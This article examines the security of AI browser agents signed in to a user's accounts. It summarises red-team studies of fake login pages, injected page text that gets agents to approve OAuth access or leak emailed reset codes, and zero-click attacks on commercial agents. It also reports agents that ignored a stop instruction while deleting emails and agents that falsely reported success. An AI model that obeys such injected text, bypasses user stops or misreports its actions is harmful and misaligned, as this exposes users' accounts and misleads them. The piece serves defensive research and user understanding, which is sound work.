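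The promise that Claude's access ends with the task applies only to the login in the vault. The website's cookie stays in the customer's Chrome profile, so Claude could return to the site the next day, still signed in as her, without requesting the login from 1Password again.

Limits on what an agent can do have to come from something other than how the password is entered. David Sacks, whom CBS News calls the White House AI czar, suggested that banks could let agents read accounts without acting in them. MacRumors reports that in November 2026 Anthropic released a personal finance feature that lets Claude read bank accounts but not move money. Both resemble permission-limited tokens.

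### Is the login page genuine?

Hiding the password from the model does little to protect a customer who types it into a criminal's copy of the electricity company's website. An agent makes this more likely in one respect, because it decides that a login is needed and chooses the page where she signs in.

In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an attacker can influence that decision. They copied 80 real web pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites, and paired them with 1,175 ordinary tasks such as searching for something or comparing options. Each copy had a pop-up that presented signing in as a necessary step, with a button leading to a login page the researchers controlled. They generated the wording automatically from the page's content, without using the agent's task or knowing which model the agent ran on.

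The agents' task descriptions included made-up sensitive details. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent entered those details in the fake form.

The researchers first ran one agent program, Browser-Use, with four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2). On average, the agents clicked through to the false login page in 93 per cent of tasks and entered the details in 86 per cent. Every page succeeded against every model at least once within nine attempts. They then kept GPT-4o and changed the agent program. Across three agent designs, the attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 68 to 89 per cent.

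Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 filled in the form most consistently once they had reached it. Guo and colleagues suggest that a stronger tendency to finish what it has started, which developers are trying to encourage, can make an agent easier to exploit here. Defences in the task instructions, the agent's standing instructions and the supervision of its actions reduced the leaks but did not end them.

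These rates don't show how likely an agent is to give away a customer's password today. Every run took the agent to a page the researchers had prepared, so the study doesn't measure how often agents come across such pages. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and newer models may resist better. The agents also had the details in their instructions, as an agent would if its user typed her password into the chat, whereas an agent that has never had the password can't type it into anything.

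The 93 per cent figure is more relevant to the other methods. An agent that accepts a false login page will ask for a takeover, open a sign-in form or send a request to the password manager. The request comes from an assistant the customer trusts, during a task she gave it, so she may not look closely at the address.

In a takeover, the user's own attention is the main protection. OpenAI's secure form adds a second model, which checks each sign-in request for signs of phishing or deception, including where the user's information would go, before the user sees it. This is sensible because a separate check may catch a page that the working agent has accepted as part of its task. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many false pages the second model catches, and an attacker may have written the page to deceive that model too.

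1Password's comparison of addresses is more dependable because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement. A copy of the electricity company's page can look perfect and still have the wrong address. The researchers' pop-up might get Claude to ask for the login, but 1Password wouldn't fill it in. Malla and Siby (2026) give another reason to keep this check outside the model in *From Monoliths to Swarms*. They study web agents that can reach the passwords saved in a Chrome profile, and point out that when several agents divide a task, each has only part of the context. The agent at the login page may find it harder to tell whether it is on the site the user asked for, or whether the credentials belong there.

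The customer can still defeat the address comparison herself. If the right login isn't suggested, 1Password advises her in its setup guide to change the website saved with the login to match the sign-in page. This helps when a company has moved its login page, but if the page is fake, 1Password will then match her login to the fake site. Address matching also doesn't protect against malicious code on the genuine site, which can read the password as the form is submitted.

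### One-time codes the agent can read

Many websites ask for a one-time code after the password, so that a stolen password isn't enough to sign in. How much this helps depends on where the code arrives.

If 1Password generates the code, it can fill it in the same way as the password, without Claude seeing it. But one approval then releases both the password and the code that was meant to back it up. A code sent by text message usually stays on the customer's phone until she types it in. The agent may be able to read a code sent by email, because many people give their agent access to their email, either through a connected app or in a signed-in browser.

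An agent with access to the customer's mailbox can read the emailed code and type it in, which she may welcome because it saves her an interruption. But the code is supposed to show that a person with access to her email is taking part in the sign-in, and the agent can now enter it with no person involved. Anthropic's statement that Claude can't see one-time codes applies to codes from the vault, not to those in an inbox Claude has permission to read.

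Password resets, which often go through the same mailbox, are a more serious problem. In a warning about prompt injection, OpenAI described an agent that has access to the user's calendar and email and is looking for a restaurant for a group dinner. A malicious comment on a web page could trick the agent into fetching a password reset code from Gmail and sending it to a hostile site, even if the agent had never seen a password.

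OpenAI advised users of that product to enable only the apps a task needs. The electricity customer could disconnect her email before asking for the invoice, unless the company sends invoices by email. She could also switch her important accounts from emailed codes to an authenticator app on her phone, which the agent can't open. Both steps are fairly easy, but the second works only if the website offers that option, and it doesn't help if access to her email is still enough to reset the login.

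### "The agent never sees your password"

If the claim is true, the password isn't in the model's history, so a prompt injection can't extract it and a leaked conversation can't reveal it. The agent also can't use it to start another session next month. If the electricity company asks for the password again before changing the customer's bank details, the agent has to go back to her. 1Password's approval for a whole working session may weaken this last protection, since the same login could still be available to fill when the site asks again.

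The evidence for the claim comes almost entirely from the companies that make it. Cohen and Culea call their design a "zero-exposure architecture", and press reports such as Help Net Security's *Claude can now sign into websites with 1Password without exposing your credentials* (2026) relay 1Password's description of it. The description is unusually detailed, which makes it more credible, but an outsider can't confirm it just by reading it.

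While 1Password fills in a password, the password is briefly on a page that Claude's extension can otherwise read, so it stays secret only if the extension doesn't read the page until 1Password has finished. 1Password says that after the initial pairing, it relies on the Claude app to report its sessions accurately. A compromised app could send its own requests, though the customer would still have to approve them. If malware controls the Mac, all of these protections may fail.

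She also has to trust the company that keeps the vault. In November 2026, 1Password disclosed a breach that began with an employee's GitHub account. 1Password said the intruder reached some customers' names and email addresses but no vault contents, MacRumors reports. Those names and addresses would still help someone target 1Password customers with fake login pages.

Anthropic says in its guide that the integration reduces the exposure of credentials, but that an AI agent in the browser "still carries risk". It tells users to check each request before approving it.

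## How web pages can misdirect a signed-in agent

Once the electricity customer's agent is signed in, an attacker can misuse her account without her password or cookie by getting the agent to click the right button, because the browser sends the resulting request with her session attached. The text that misdirects the agent can be on a page unconnected to the electricity company, such as a forum thread about tariffs that the agent opens during the task.

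### Why the usual defences don't stop it

Websites guard against outsiders acting through a signed-in user mostly by looking for something fake, such as a forged request. A misled agent passes that check because it submits the real form from the user's real session.

The defence against clickjacking fails for a similar reason. In clickjacking, an attacker loads a genuine page in a disguised frame, and the victim clicks a button on it without realising. Websites prevent this by blocking other sites from framing their pages. Hossen points out that the block doesn't affect an agent, which opens the page in the normal way. Binding the cookie to a device doesn't help either, since the cookie never leaves the device.

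The agent's request is valid except that the customer didn't ask for it, and the electricity company's server has no record of what she asked the agent to do.

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks that took data out of the browser and confused one session with another. It didn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Its main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to agents, which Wang and colleagues also want.

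The customer may never see the text that misleads her agent. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) lists places where an agent that reads a page as text can pick up instructions. Some, such as reviews and comments, are in plain view. Others are image descriptions, the labels that screen readers read aloud, and the grey hints in empty text boxes. Many agents read the screen-reader labels by design, as part of the accessibility tree.

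### An approval the user never asked for

When an application requests lasting access to someone's account, the service shows the account holder a consent screen and grants access only if they approve. Criminals have long tried to lure people to genuine consent screens for applications that the criminals control. Hossen tested whether text on a web page could get an agent, rather than a person, to click the approve button.

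The experiment used a local web server to simulate every site involved. In the first scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. In a two-sentence note added to the page, an attacker claimed that an "access review" had to be cleared before the export could go ahead, and linked to the review on a separate origin. The review was actually a consent screen for giving an application called Billing Export Helper access to the user's account. The note read like an ordinary office instruction and didn't tell the agent to ignore the user.

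The second scenario involved a webhook, a web address where a service automatically sends notices of events in an account. The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, which listed an attacker's address as still needing to be registered. This case is harder to judge because the user had delegated setup work, which includes registering an address, but she hadn't chosen who would receive her account's billing events.

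Hossen ran the agents in June 2026 using the Browser-Use program, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Without a defence, the agents approved the access in 53 of 53 runs and registered the address in 20 of 20, so every attack succeeded. Each consent screen listed a permission with "privileged" in its name, and ten of the 53 screens also included an instruction to review the details before approving. In one final report to the user, GPT-5.5 wrote that it had verified and approved the request so the export could proceed.

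When a harmless note replaced the attacker's, none of 92 runs sent a request to approve or register anything. In 72 of those runs, the harmless page also had no link to the consent screen, which slightly weakens the comparison. The other 20, all from the webhook scenario, kept the link to the settings page, so they are better evidence that the attacker's note caused the behaviour.

The success rate depended on the model and the wording. On a different version of the pages, the older GPT-5.4 approved the access in 4 of 10 runs, while Haiku approved it in all 10. A less direct note in small print worked on Haiku in 4 of 10 runs and never on GPT-5.4. The 73 out of 73 result came from tests of two models in one agent program, with a direct note in the main text of a page.

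### A rule for the model and a check at the service

Hossen gave Haiku a written policy stating that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but seven of 10 attacks still succeeded. One of 10 user-requested approvals failed to go through.

The same policy looked much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. In that version, the page's code marked the note as untrusted and the consent screen used the same technical vocabulary as the policy. The experiment can't show which cue helped, because the two versions differed in several ways and ten runs leave a wide margin of error (35 to 93 per cent for the version with seven successes). It does show that a test can make a defence look stronger than it would be against real attackers, who don't label their text as untrusted.

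The other remedy enforces the same rule outside the model. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises, such as which application may have access to which account or which webhook address the agent may register. Hossen calls this list an authority envelope. The service refuses any request that isn't on it. If the user asks only for a summary, the list is empty and the service refuses every approval.

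With this check in place, the agents were as easily misled as before. They sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs and often tried again after a refusal, but the service rejected all 103 requests. It allowed the action in all 73 control runs in which the user had named it, so it wasn't stopping the attacks by refusing everything.

In one test, the user authorised access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page asked for a similarly named account, Billing Workspace. Haiku submitted the wrong account in all 5 runs, and the service refused each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all 8 of its runs and approved nothing. The service could refuse Haiku's requests only because the authorisation list named the account as well as the application.

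The attacker could still influence the user after the request was refused. In 49 of the 53 consent runs with the check, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access review herself, usually in the attacker's words. In two more, it wrongly said that the access had been approved. A customer who trusts her assistant might then click the button herself, giving genuine approval. Hossen recommends that the service's decision reach the user directly rather than through the agent's summary.

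These results come from a test service that had no login and never asked the user to authenticate again. Many real services ask for a password or fingerprint before they give an application lasting access, which would have interrupted at least some of the attacks.

Producing the list is the larger difficulty. In the experiment it came either from the configuration file or from a small program that recognised two fixed sentence forms and returned an empty list for everything else. People don't usually give such precise instructions. A customer who asks an agent to "sort out my electricity account" hasn't named an application, account or address. A program that tried to work out what her request authorises would refuse some things she wanted and allow others she didn't. Even in the webhook scenario, the check would have refused a legitimate address, and the user would have had to repeat the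 task with the address included.

The service also has to identify when an agent is using the session and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't write to. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both the agents and the service, so it could build this now. The electricity customer would have to wait for her supplier to build it. Even then, the check protects only the actions it covers, and an attacker could look for another way to get the same result.

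### What separated the riskier browsers from the safer ones

In the consent attack, the agent followed a link from one site to another. A web page can also contain a frame from a different site, which is how many advertisements appear. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington examined what agents do with such frames. They tested seven products in January and February 2026, using websites they had built.

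In the tests, four agents met the conditions for an attack across sites: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet. Each could read a frame from another site and type into pages, so it could take text from one site and pass it to another. Brave's assistant Leo, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and the AI mode in Firefox had neither ability. Firefox was the most restrictive, because it gave the model only the text of the outer page in a prepared prompt. Atlas didn't read the frames either when its agent mode was off, so turning that mode on made the browser riskier.

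Copilot was in the safer group, but it was the only agent that read tabs from different sites without asking the user. It couldn't, however, type what it read into another page. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, which reports the tab-reading weakness openly.

On Atlas, the researchers used an outer page to steal the content of a frame, and a frame to steal the content of the page around it. The second attack is more worrying for people with online accounts, because sites usually stop other sites from framing their private pages but may show third-party advertisements on those pages. If the electricity company sold advertising space beside the invoices, a malicious advertisement could try to collect the customer's name and address this way.

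For the other three products, the study identified the conditions for an attack but didn't find one that worked. In one deliberately simple test, the researchers asked each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas obeyed, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection. That objection is partly fair for this test, since the user had told the agent to follow the page. But the researchers were studying what would happen once an injection succeeded, and a model's refusal of a simple attempt is little assurance that it would refuse a better one. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which a second model keeps rewriting the injected text to make it more effective.

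Two of the agents had abilities that would make a successful injection worse. Atlas in agent mode and Claude in Chrome could both read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude could also run its own scripts in a page, including inside frames from other sites, because it is an extension with access to every site. On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner single out Claude in Chrome for caution.

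They also found a risk that requires no prompt injection. Several agents mixed up information from different sites in their record of past conversations. If the customer had once visited a fake page with a false telephone number for her bank, the agent might give her that number weeks later, when nothing linked it to that page.

The University of Washington reports that the researchers had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. The paper recommends that people avoid these browsers for now.

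### Attacks on products in everyday use

Zenity, an AI security company, attacked the products with text that strangers could plausibly send or post. It published its first findings, about Comet, in March 2026, and presented results for five products at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August. Each attack began with a routine user request, such as summarising recent emails or handling a calendar invitation. Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click anything malicious.

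The researchers used a method they call intent collision, which blends the attacker's goal with the user's request so that the two look like one task. The note in the consent experiment had a similar effect. The table gives the main outcomes, as reported by SC Media and in SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*.

| Product | What the misled agent did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Messaged the user's WhatsApp contacts, had an Amazon order sent to the attacker, made private code public | OpenAI acknowledged the report |
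| Claude in Chrome | Sent out the contents of a mailbox, shared Google Drive files, helped take over Slack and X accounts | Anthropic classed the reports as "informative" |
| Comet | Read files on the computer, took passwords from 1Password and changed the vault's master password | Perplexity blocked the agent's access to local files |
| Edge with Copilot | Opened a malicious website that ran malware | Microsoft didn't patch everything reported |
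| Gemini in Chrome | Deleted servers rented from Amazon | Google patched everything reported and paid a $1,000 reward |

In the WhatsApp attack, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned on X. Hidden instructions on the newsletter's page sent the agent to the user's open WhatsApp session, where it messaged every contact. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the message asked the recipients to sign up too, so the attack could spread. The agent sent the messages from the user's own account, so WhatsApp treated them as hers. The attack did not break WhatsApp's encryption.

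In the Amazon attack, Atlas put an item in the user's basket and added a new delivery address, but OpenAI's protections stopped it from completing the purchase. The agent then asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. OpenAI had not blocked this second way of buying, just as a check at one point of a service can leave an equivalent action unprotected.

The attack on Claude in Chrome demonstrated the danger of emailed codes. The attacker started a sign-in or password reset for the victim's Slack or X account, and the agent watched the victim's Gmail for the code and passed it on. Zenity reported the attack to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. SecurityWeek described the Claude and Atlas findings as still unpatched in August.

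Perplexity's repair is the most instructive because, like the check at the service in the consent experiment, it holds even if the model is completely fooled. According to TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked*, the company changed the browser so that its agent cannot open files on the user's computer, whatever instructions a page or prompt contains, though the user still can. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reports that Perplexity made the repair before Zenity went public.

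A fix like that is easy to apply to local files, because few browsing tasks need them. It is much harder to apply to reading a web page and then acting on another site, because people want the agent to do that. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Bargury is Zenity's chief technology officer and has an interest in presenting the problem as a deep one, but the vendors' responses mostly fit his description. All except Google told Zenity that they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or didn't think them worth fixing. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and extended the protections to other browsing features.

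The findings don't reliably rank the products. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes Atlas as the most hardened browser the company had tested, while SC Media thought only Gemini in Chrome did well. Edge was among the safer products in the Washington study in February, but six months later Zenity had led Edge's agent to a malicious site. The two teams may have tested different versions or features. Zenity's demonstrations show that attacks are possible but not how often they work, so they can't be compared with the consent experiment's result of 73 out of 73.

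OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, but its browser extension also works among the user's existing logins, which is the arrangement that the attacks exploited.

### Tricks that were written for people

A page can mislead an AI agent without containing instructions for it. Datta, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* that security researchers have concentrated on prompt injection and neglected older scams aimed at human visitors. They catalogued 20 attacks of both kinds and built 18. Ten threats from the ordinary web reappeared, often in a stronger form, once page content could influence an agent. The researchers repeated 14 of the attacks on four models from several companies, and they worked there too.

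One explanation is that the agent can't tell a step in its task from a traditional web scam. Using the web often means doing what pages ask, such as closing a banner, confirming an address or signing in again, so an agent that refused all such requests would finish few tasks. People learn to recognise suspicious requests but still often misjudge them.

Defences that search pages for text addressed to an AI might catch a hidden command to forward emails, but they would have less reason to stop a visible message telling every visitor that a payment has failed and they must enter new bank details. *Harness Matters* (2026) treats deceptive design as one of the two main practical risks to web agents, alongside prompt injection. It gives less weight to invisible changes to images or text that confuse a model, because attackers have to tailor those to one model at a time.

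### What a success rate measures

In 2025, Shapira and colleagues reported that their automatically generated attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, even against agents with built-in safety mechanisms. The attacker needed only to be able to post on public websites. Developers have since trained their models against such attacks, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. But Hossen notes that companies with browser agents, including Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025, still reported some successful attacks after applying their defences.

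A developer's reported attack success rate for its own product is hard to interpret without the test conditions. A low rate means less if the testers used a fixed set of attacks than if they kept adapting them to the defences. Its meaning also depends on whether they tested the model alone or the whole product, with its filters and confirmation requests switched on, and on what counted as success. In WASP, an earlier benchmark, agents began to follow injected instructions far more often than they completed the attacker's goal. A long attack gives the agent many chances to fail, whereas approving access takes one click, which may partly explain why the consent attack succeeded so consistently.

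*Harness Matters* compares the security of web agents across different harnesses and warns that research findings are often tied to the agents tested. The harness determines what the model sees of a page and which actions it can take, so a rate measured in one harness may not hold in another, even with the same model.

Small rates also add up when an agent works every day. Suppose a hostile page succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and an unattended agent reads one such page a day for 30 days. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. Both assumptions are invented, and one hostile page a day is probably far too many for someone who only downloads invoices. The customer's risk depends on how often her agent reads hostile text, which none of these experiments measured.

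### Her own browser compared with a cloud browser

The experiments and demonstrations described here took place before OpenAI's current cloud browser began accepting logins on 25 August 2026. They were run in test environments or in browsers on a user's own computer, so how far they apply to a signed-in cloud browser has to be inferred from what each attack needed.

| Attack | What it needed | In a signed-in cloud browser |
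|---|---|---|
| Approving an application's access | A session at the service that grants it | Would apply equally |
| Taking data from a frame | An agent that reads other sites' frames and types into pages | Would apply if the agent has both abilities |
| Sending WhatsApp messages or ordering from Amazon | Existing sessions on those sites | Would apply only if the user had signed in to them there |
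| Passing on emailed codes | Access to the user's mailbox | Would apply if the mailbox were signed in there, and perhaps through a connected email app |
| Taking passwords from a password manager | An unlocked vault within the agent's reach | Would apply only if the remote browser could reach the vault |
| Reading local files | An agent with access to the user's computer | Wouldn't reach the user's files |
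| Running malware | A browser that opens the malicious site | Would threaten the provider's computer first |

The cloud browser's clearest advantage is that it keeps the agent away from the customer's computer. Bargury criticises Gemini and Edge for letting their agents reach programs running on the user's machine, and Comet for opening up the user's files. A page that misleads a cloud agent cannot use it to reach the programs or files on the customer's computer.

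Her other advantage is that the cloud browser has fewer logins, though this advantage shrinks with every site she signs in to there. If the cloud browser is signed in only to her electricity account, an instruction to message her contacts fails because there is no WhatsApp session to use. A separate browser on her own computer would give her the same protection.

Neither arrangement protects the electricity account itself, because the company's server receives the same kind of request whether it comes from her laptop or OpenAI's computers. If she was watching her own browser, she might see the agent submit the request. In a background task, the first sign might be the agent's summary, which the consent experiment gives good reason not to rely on.

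An approval also outlasts the session in which the agent gave it. If the customer deletes every cookie in the cloud browser, the agent loses access to her electricity account, but the attacker's application does not. She would have to remove the application from the list of connected applications in her account settings.

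## What a watching user can catch and stop

If a page sends the agent to the form for changing the customer's bank details, she can prevent the change only in the few seconds between the form opening and the agent submitting it. She has a chance to do so if she is watching, but if she has gone out, she may not learn of the change until a refund fails to arrive.

### What watching adds

Users need a way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on the model obeying them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Both instructions were only text for the model to interpret. If the agent is running in her own browser, the electricity customer can close the tab whatever the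 model does. A task in a cloud browser keeps running when she closes her laptop, so she has to stop it from the ChatGPT conversation.

A watching user can also supply facts that the task left out. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 employees of a large technology company a research agent called Magentic-UI, which shows its browser live. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

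A user who has watched the agent also knows what it did. If it changed the wrong setting, she knows where to change it back.

After a background task, she has to work this out from a summary, a log or the consequences. In the consent experiment, most of the agents' final answers passed the attacker's request on to the user as advice. A log can mislead her too. In the aquarium study, one participant also ordered a pizza with side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the basket, but the browser showed only two.

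Agents often don't check whether an action has worked, so they can report success when it has failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests on websites altered to make tasks harder. One group of alterations mainly tested whether an agent checked the state of the site after acting. Six text-based agents failed 70 per cent of the 504 runs in that group, and failure rates for individual models ranged from 62 to 94 per cent.

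Even a company's own records may not include an agent's clicks. For ChatGPT agent, which has since been withdrawn, OpenAI's compliance logs for business customers included conversations about agent tasks but not the agent's individual actions.

### From live viewing to later review

A user can start supervising an agent before it begins work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides watching live and reviewing finished work, the developers set limits in advance and worked out a plan with the agent. The electricity customer sets a simple limit when she asks for one invoice instead of telling the agent to sort out her account.

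A user can watch the agent continuously when the browser is in front of her, as with Claude in Chrome or the browser in OpenAI's desktop app, where she can also annotate pages as the agent works. With the cloud browser, she mostly follows progress in the conversation unless she takes over.

ChatGPT agent and later Atlas included OpenAI's watch mode, which required users to watch the agent on some sites. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer on how it worked in Atlas. When the agent was on a sensitive site, the browser alerted the user and paused the agent unless the user kept the tab active.

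Willison tried this on the code-hosting site GitHub and on an online banking site. Neither seemed to trigger watch mode, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick test soon after the launch, and it may not show a fault in watch mode. OpenAI may not have classed those two sites as sensitive, or the tab may have counted as active while he was using another application. But a user relying on the safeguard on her bank's site would have had no easy way to tell whether it was working.

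Even when it works, watch mode checks only that a page is open, a poor measure of whether anyone is reading it. Willison compares watch mode to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel. OpenAI has withdrawn both products. Its guide to the cloud browser describes no watch mode, and requiring one would defeat the purpose of a browser that people can leave unattended.

Confirmations let the user be elsewhere until the agent reaches an important step. OpenAI says the cloud browser is designed to ask in the chat before an action, such as a booking or payment, that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal or account commitment. By default, ChatGPT also asks before opening each new site, but the user can let it approve addresses that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Allowing a site doesn't turn off confirmations for important actions.

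*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites earlier research in which users preferred to confirm an agent's intermediate steps, because an early error can spoil every later step and force a restart. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the possible damage. Harmless navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. The paper also favours drafts and other actions the user can undo. If the customer wanted to switch tariff, such an agent would fill in the form and leave it unsent.

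Review afterwards suits tasks with a result the user can check. She can open a downloaded invoice and read the month at the top, and she learns almost as much as she would have by watching the download. But if the agent has switched her tariff, she can only find out afterwards that she has a change to undo.

### How much people notice

Researchers worried about people supervising machines long before browser agents existed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors but also takes away the practice they need to step in when something fails. Later studies found that people monitor a reliable system less closely. Yan reviews research on security prompts, which found that people overlook or misunderstand the permissions they grant, and that repeated requests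 may make later ones less effective.

Recent experiments have measured what people catch when they supervise AI agents. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the one closest to watch mode. Dark patterns are page designs that manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. The table compares the paper's results with those of three other studies.

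| Study | Participants | What they supervised | What they caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 22 adults | Recordings of OpenAI's Operator on pages with 16 dark patterns | Avoided the manipulation in 25 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pattern |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology company employees | A browser agent's finished answers, half of them wrong | 13 of 24 wrong answers with each of two displays |
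| Yan | 113 people without a software background, in three groups | A simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of them beyond the user's request | About 60 per cent when approving every action, about 40 per cent under their own rules |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | A coding agent whose work sometimes had a hidden defect | 10 of 36 defects in the first round, 18 of 35 in the second |

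Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't state the figure of 13 in 24, but it follows from their accuracy and confidence scores. Yan's percentages are also calculated from published totals, so they are approximate.

Tang and colleagues had each participant do eight tasks alone and oversee Operator, an early OpenAI browser agent, on eight others. Participants could pause the recording or skip the rest of a task, but they couldn't steer the agent. Supervision seemed to help, as participants avoided a bad default setting in 33 per cent of cases when working alone and 80 per cent when overseeing Operator. Tang and colleagues claim an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their own rates show 10 improvements, four ties and two declines.

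The comparison also overstates how much the human supervisors helped, because it compares them with people working alone rather than with an unsupervised agent. In earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. The supervisor's decision mattered most for those five, where the avoidance rate under supervision ranged from 25 to 82 per cent. The rate was lowest on pages that demanded an unnecessary registration. People working alone avoided that trap more often, in 40 per cent of cases.

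Supervisors had trouble partly because they focused on whatever the agent was working on. Several noticed only the product it had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and they also often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

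Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had an easier job because the work was finished, they knew they were judging whether it was correct, and they had about five minutes and free use of the web for each answer. They still missed almost half of the wrong answers. A redesigned display, with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster but didn't help them find more. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7 on average) than with the old one (3.6), perhaps because the ticks beside the requirements reassured them.

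In an earlier study with the same agent, people caught 39 per cent of wrong answers when they saw its work as a flowchart and 65 per cent when they saw requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A customer reading a tidy account of how the agent found her invoice could make the same mistake.

People are also poor judges of their own supervision. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed a hidden defect. An obvious failure made them more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and most people find code harder to read than a web page. Participants with more Python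 skill were better at detecting defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. By analogy, knowing what her electricity bill normally looks like may help the customer more than months of practice with agents.

None of the four studies tested people against a live prompt injection. The customer can't see hidden instructions, but she may see their effect. In the consent experiment, a person watching would have had a fair chance of finding it odd that a request for a summary ended at a consent screen, if the screen stayed up long enough to read.

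### Approval fatigue

Confirmations are meant to solve the problem of speed by making the agent wait, but they work only if the user reads them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of consent prompts for agents, three of 16 people said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had switched to automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

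A browser agent shouldn't need to ask hundreds of times to fetch an invoice, but Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that users pay more attention when there are fewer prompts. One group was asked to approve each of the 18 actions separately. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group stopped less of the agent's overreach.

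Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed those decisions until the questions came up during the day, and people then usually said yes. The 35 people in this group faced 245 actions beyond what they had requested, seven each, and 148 went ahead, 133 of them with the user's approval. The group that was asked to approve every action blocked about 20 percentage points more. Nobody's own money or messages were at risk in the simulation, which may have made people more careless. But fatigue from too many prompts can't fully explain the approvals, since the group with fewer prompts did worse.

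The content of a prompt also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises prompts that ask "Allow this action?" without any context. The customer can judge a request to send future refunds to a particular bank account, but she has no basis for judging a request to click "Continue" and will probably approve it because the task needs it.

### What a catch rate is worth over many tasks

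Even an unreliable supervisor reduces risk. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful action in a share *p* of tasks, and the user stops a share *q* of those attempts. The chance of a completed harm in one task is then *p*(1 − *q*). By the same reasoning as for an agent that reads a hostile page every day, the chance of at least one completed harm in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *q*))ⁿ.

The table uses *p* = 1 per cent and *n* = 100. Both inputs are illustrative and don't come from any product.

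| Share of harmful attempts the user stops | Chance of at least one completed harm in 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| None (unwatched) | 63 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 5 per cent |

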